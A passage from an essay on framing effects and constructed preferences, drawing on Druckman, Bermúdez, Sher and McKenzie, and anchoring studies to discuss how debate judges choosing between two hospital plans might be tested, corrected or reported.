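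Druckman cites experiments by Thomas Nelson, Zoe Oxley and their colleagues that support this defense. Participants thought consciously about how much each consideration mattered, rather than automatically adopting the last frame they had heard. People also reject frames. In a study of news articles about the 1992 Los Angeles riots, unprejudiced readers became more liberal after reading an article that blamed the violence on individuals rather than social conditions.

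A relevant consideration can even weaken the effect of an irrelevant one. In one experiment, Druckman gave students the disease problem and labeled the programs either "A" and "B" or as the Democrats' and Republicans' programs.

| Label on the safe program | Chose it, "saved" wording | Chose it, "die" wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 68% | 24% | 44 points |
| Student's own party | 74% | 59% | 15 points |
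| Opposing party | 29% | 18% | 11 points |

The party labels gave students something more informative to rely on than the wording, though Druckman admits that following a party can also expose people to manipulation.

His argument about new considerations works well for a judge who learns something from the frame, but less well for the hospital judge, who has heard about both total lives and equal chances by the end of the debate, whichever question the organizers asked. At that point the question can't add a new consideration, but it can still change how much weight the judge gives each one.

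Some judges may also take the question literally. The City plan saves more lives, so a judge asked "Which plan saves more lives?" can correctly name it without endorsing it. To avoid this, the organizers should use the question only to introduce the debate and end every version with the same request, such as "Which plan should the health service adopt?"

### Valuing one outcome in two ways

Bermúdez, who also made the case in a 2020 book, argues that a person can reasonably value an outcome differently under two frames while knowing that it is the same outcome. His main example comes from Aeschylus's play *Agamemnon*. The Greek fleet can't sail for Troy, and Agamemnon learns that the wind will return only if he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. He prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter,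 even though following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

If *o* is an outcome, F₁ and F₂ are two frames for it, and *A* is the alternative, the pattern is

F₁(o) ≻ A ≻ F₂(o),

where ≻ means "is preferred to". Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. A judge of the hospital plans could have them too, by preferring the City plan to the Even plan when it means saving as many people as possible, and the Even plan to the City plan when the latter means giving up on the countryside.

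Ordinary cyclical preferences, such as preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, are widely considered irrational because whichever option a person picks, they prefer another. Bermúdez denies that quasi-cyclical preferences have this flaw, because in his view people always choose between outcomes under some description. A reason that is obvious in one frame may be almost invisible in another. Someone who wants to weigh a complicated decision properly should therefore look at it in more than one frame, and may find that each supports a different preference. Bermúdez requires that the frames not contradict each other or rest on false beliefs.

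He adds that reframing can be useful. In a 1975 experiment on self-control, children could have a small treat right away or wait for a larger one. Those who thought of marshmallows as "white, puffy clouds" and pretzels as little brown logs waited 13 minutes on average, while those who thought about how the treats tasted waited five minutes.

Daniel Dohrn doubts that quasi-cyclical preferences exist. In *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?* (2024), he argues that a preference should help explain what someone deliberately chooses. Shakespeare's Macbeth kills King Duncan although he also feels a duty to protect him. We can call that duty an outweighed reason or desire without claiming that Macbeth preferred to spare the king. Bermúdez takes Macbeth's later regret as evidence that the preference to spare Duncan survived, but Dohrn replies that Macbeth may have changed his mind, or may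 still have conflicting desires. Dohrn also objects that even if some reasons move us only within a frame, it doesn't follow that the resulting preferences belong to a frame.

Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, objects that Bermúdez pays too little attention to whether the frames are equivalent. This is a fair worry about the hospital, because a health service could adopt the City plan without having the attitude that "giving up on the countryside" suggests.

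Dohrn's objection seems strong once the judge has to decide, because the health service can adopt only one plan. Bermúdez has a better case about the deliberation beforehand. A judge who feels the force of both frames understands the decision better than one who sees only totals. That supports asking for the judge's reasons under both frames and reporting them with the verdict, even if we call them conflicting reasons instead of conflicting preferences.

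### When neither plan ranks above the other

Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, agree with much of Bermúdez's conclusion but reach it differently. They argue that description invariance assumes rational preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, a person either prefers one or considers them exactly equal in value. This assumption is demanding, because someone might think a mug is worth between $5 and $10 without having an exact price at which buying it and keeping the money are equally good.

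Suppose a judge thinks giving every patient an equal chance is worth somewhere between six and fifteen lives. The City plan saves 100 patients. By this judge's values, an equal-chances plan that saves 97 is definitely better, and one that saves 80 is definitely worse. The Even plan saves 90, ten fewer than City, so neither plan is definitely better than the other. The judge may choose City when asked one question and Even when asked the other without choosing a plan that is worse by their own values.

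Such gaps can come from imprecise values, as with the mug, or from conflicting ones. Sher and McKenzie illustrate conflict with Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man who must choose between supporting his mother and fighting the Nazis. He accepts his duties as a son and as a citizen, but has no higher principle to settle which comes first. They suggest he needs to consider the choice from both points of view. In their view, the leading formal models can't explain how he should then combine them, because those models assume that people have already done so.

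A series of acceptable choices can still lead to a worse result. Suppose the health service has an equal-chances plan that saves 92 people. The judge, thinking about total lives, replaces it with the City plan, which saves 100. A year later, thinking about equal chances, the judge replaces that with an equal-chances plan that saves 88. Each switch is acceptable on its own, because differences of 8 and 12 lives both lie within the judge's range. But the service ends up with a plan that is as equal as its first and saves four fewer people. Institutions therefore have a good reason to stay consistent over time, even if either verdict would have been reasonable at first.

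### Judging how a preference was built

If Slovic is right, people with incomplete preferences who have to choose anyway often construct a preference on the spot. In 1991, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked whether people have well-formed values on almost any topic, so that a researcher only has to ask properly, or just a few basic values from which they have to work out the rest. The second seems more likely for the choice between the hospital plans, since that choice is unfamiliar to most people.

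In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) compare measuring preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, because the researcher helps build a set of values instead of uncovering an existing one. Builders follow codes that prevent common faults, and Payne and colleagues propose a similar "building code" for questions about preferences. The code should depend on the purpose. Organizers who want to predict how the public will react to the City plan, for instance, should describe it with the same slant newspapers will use, but they should remove the slant if they want a judgment to guide policy.

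For the hospital debate, a code might require judges to read both sides' reasons, see both the total survivors and the total deaths, state the trade-off in more than one way, and explain their verdict. Druckman cites several studies in which framing effects tended to disappear when people explained their choice.

A code of this kind changes what it means to correct a verdict. If the judge had no earlier view on how many lives equality is worth, the organizers can't correct the verdict to match one. They can only assess how well the judge reached it. Two judges could both follow the code and still disagree without either making a mistake.

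### Orderly answers to an arbitrary question

A preference can also be poorly founded without looking inconsistent. In the best-known experiment in Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), *Coherent Arbitrariness*, 55 MBA students turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price. They said whether they would pay that price for each of six products, and then stated the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. The digits have no bearing on what a keyboard is worth, but they anchored the students' valuations.

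The answers were still orderly. More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above a lesser one. In another experiment, students named the payment they would need to listen to an unpleasant sound. They asked for about 60 cents on average if they had first considered an offer of 50 cents, and about 40 if they had first considered 10. Both groups demanded more for longer sounds. Ariely and colleagues found that experience did not reduce the anchor's influence, and concluded that orderly valuations can give an illusion of stable underlying preferences.

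The effect may be smaller than these figures suggest. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014), Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the sound experiment and found weaker anchoring.

The same thing could happen in the hospital debate. Suppose an analyst asks one judge, "Would you accept three fewer survivors to give everyone an equal chance?" and asks another the same question about 30. The first judge decides to accept at most six fewer survivors, and the second at most 20. They would then choose as follows between the City plan, which saves 100 people, and various equal-chances plans.

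| Survivors under the equal-chances plan | Judge with a limit of 6 | Judge with a limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | Equal chances | Equal chances |
| 90 (the Even plan) | City plan | Equal chances |
| 75 | City plan | City plan |

Both judges respond sensibly when the number of lives changes. Each could also keep the same verdict when the organizers reverse the speeches, count deaths instead of survivors, or measure the trade-off by another method. Each would then pass a consistency check, because the check compares a judge's answers only with each other and the anchor has shifted them all together. But the two judges disagree about the decision, possibly because of a number that an analyst picked at random.

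Organizers can detect this by randomly assigning judges different starting numbers and comparing the groups, as pollsters do in a split ballot. With an AI judge, they can try each starting number in a fresh session. If the limits rise and fall with the starting numbers, a stable verdict from any one judge is weak evidence of a settled value.

### Correct, report or leave open

When a verdict flips between two versions, the right response depends on whether the judge still thinks the difference matters after seeing both side by side. It rarely matters whether outcomes are counted in survivors or deaths, so the organizers should correct a verdict that depends on that choice. They should also correct one that depends on an arbitrary starting number, since no one would defend a hospital plan by citing that number.

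If the judge stands by both reactions, the organizers should report the conflict. Druckman's and Bermúdez's accounts both support reporting it, although they differ on whether the judge's preferences violate invariance.

Sometimes the evidence supports the stronger conclusion that the judge's values don't settle the question. To test this, the organizers could vary the number of people an equal-chances plan saves and see where the judge's verdict changes with the frame. If it changes at 90 but holds at 80 and 97, the judge has real values, but they don't settle the case at 90. If it changes at every number, the judge may not be weighing the lives at all.

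This test also guards against a tactic that underdetermination would invite. A debater with a weak case might seek a draw by trying to persuade the judge that no answer is better than another. That claim would be hard to maintain if the judge firmly rejected the debater's plan after a small change in the numbers.

Even if the question is found to be underdetermined, the health service still has to decide. It could draw lots or let an elected official choose. Either way, it should record how many lives it has accepted losing for equal chances and apply the same trade-off next time. Otherwise, it may make the exchange that left it with 88 survivors instead of 92.
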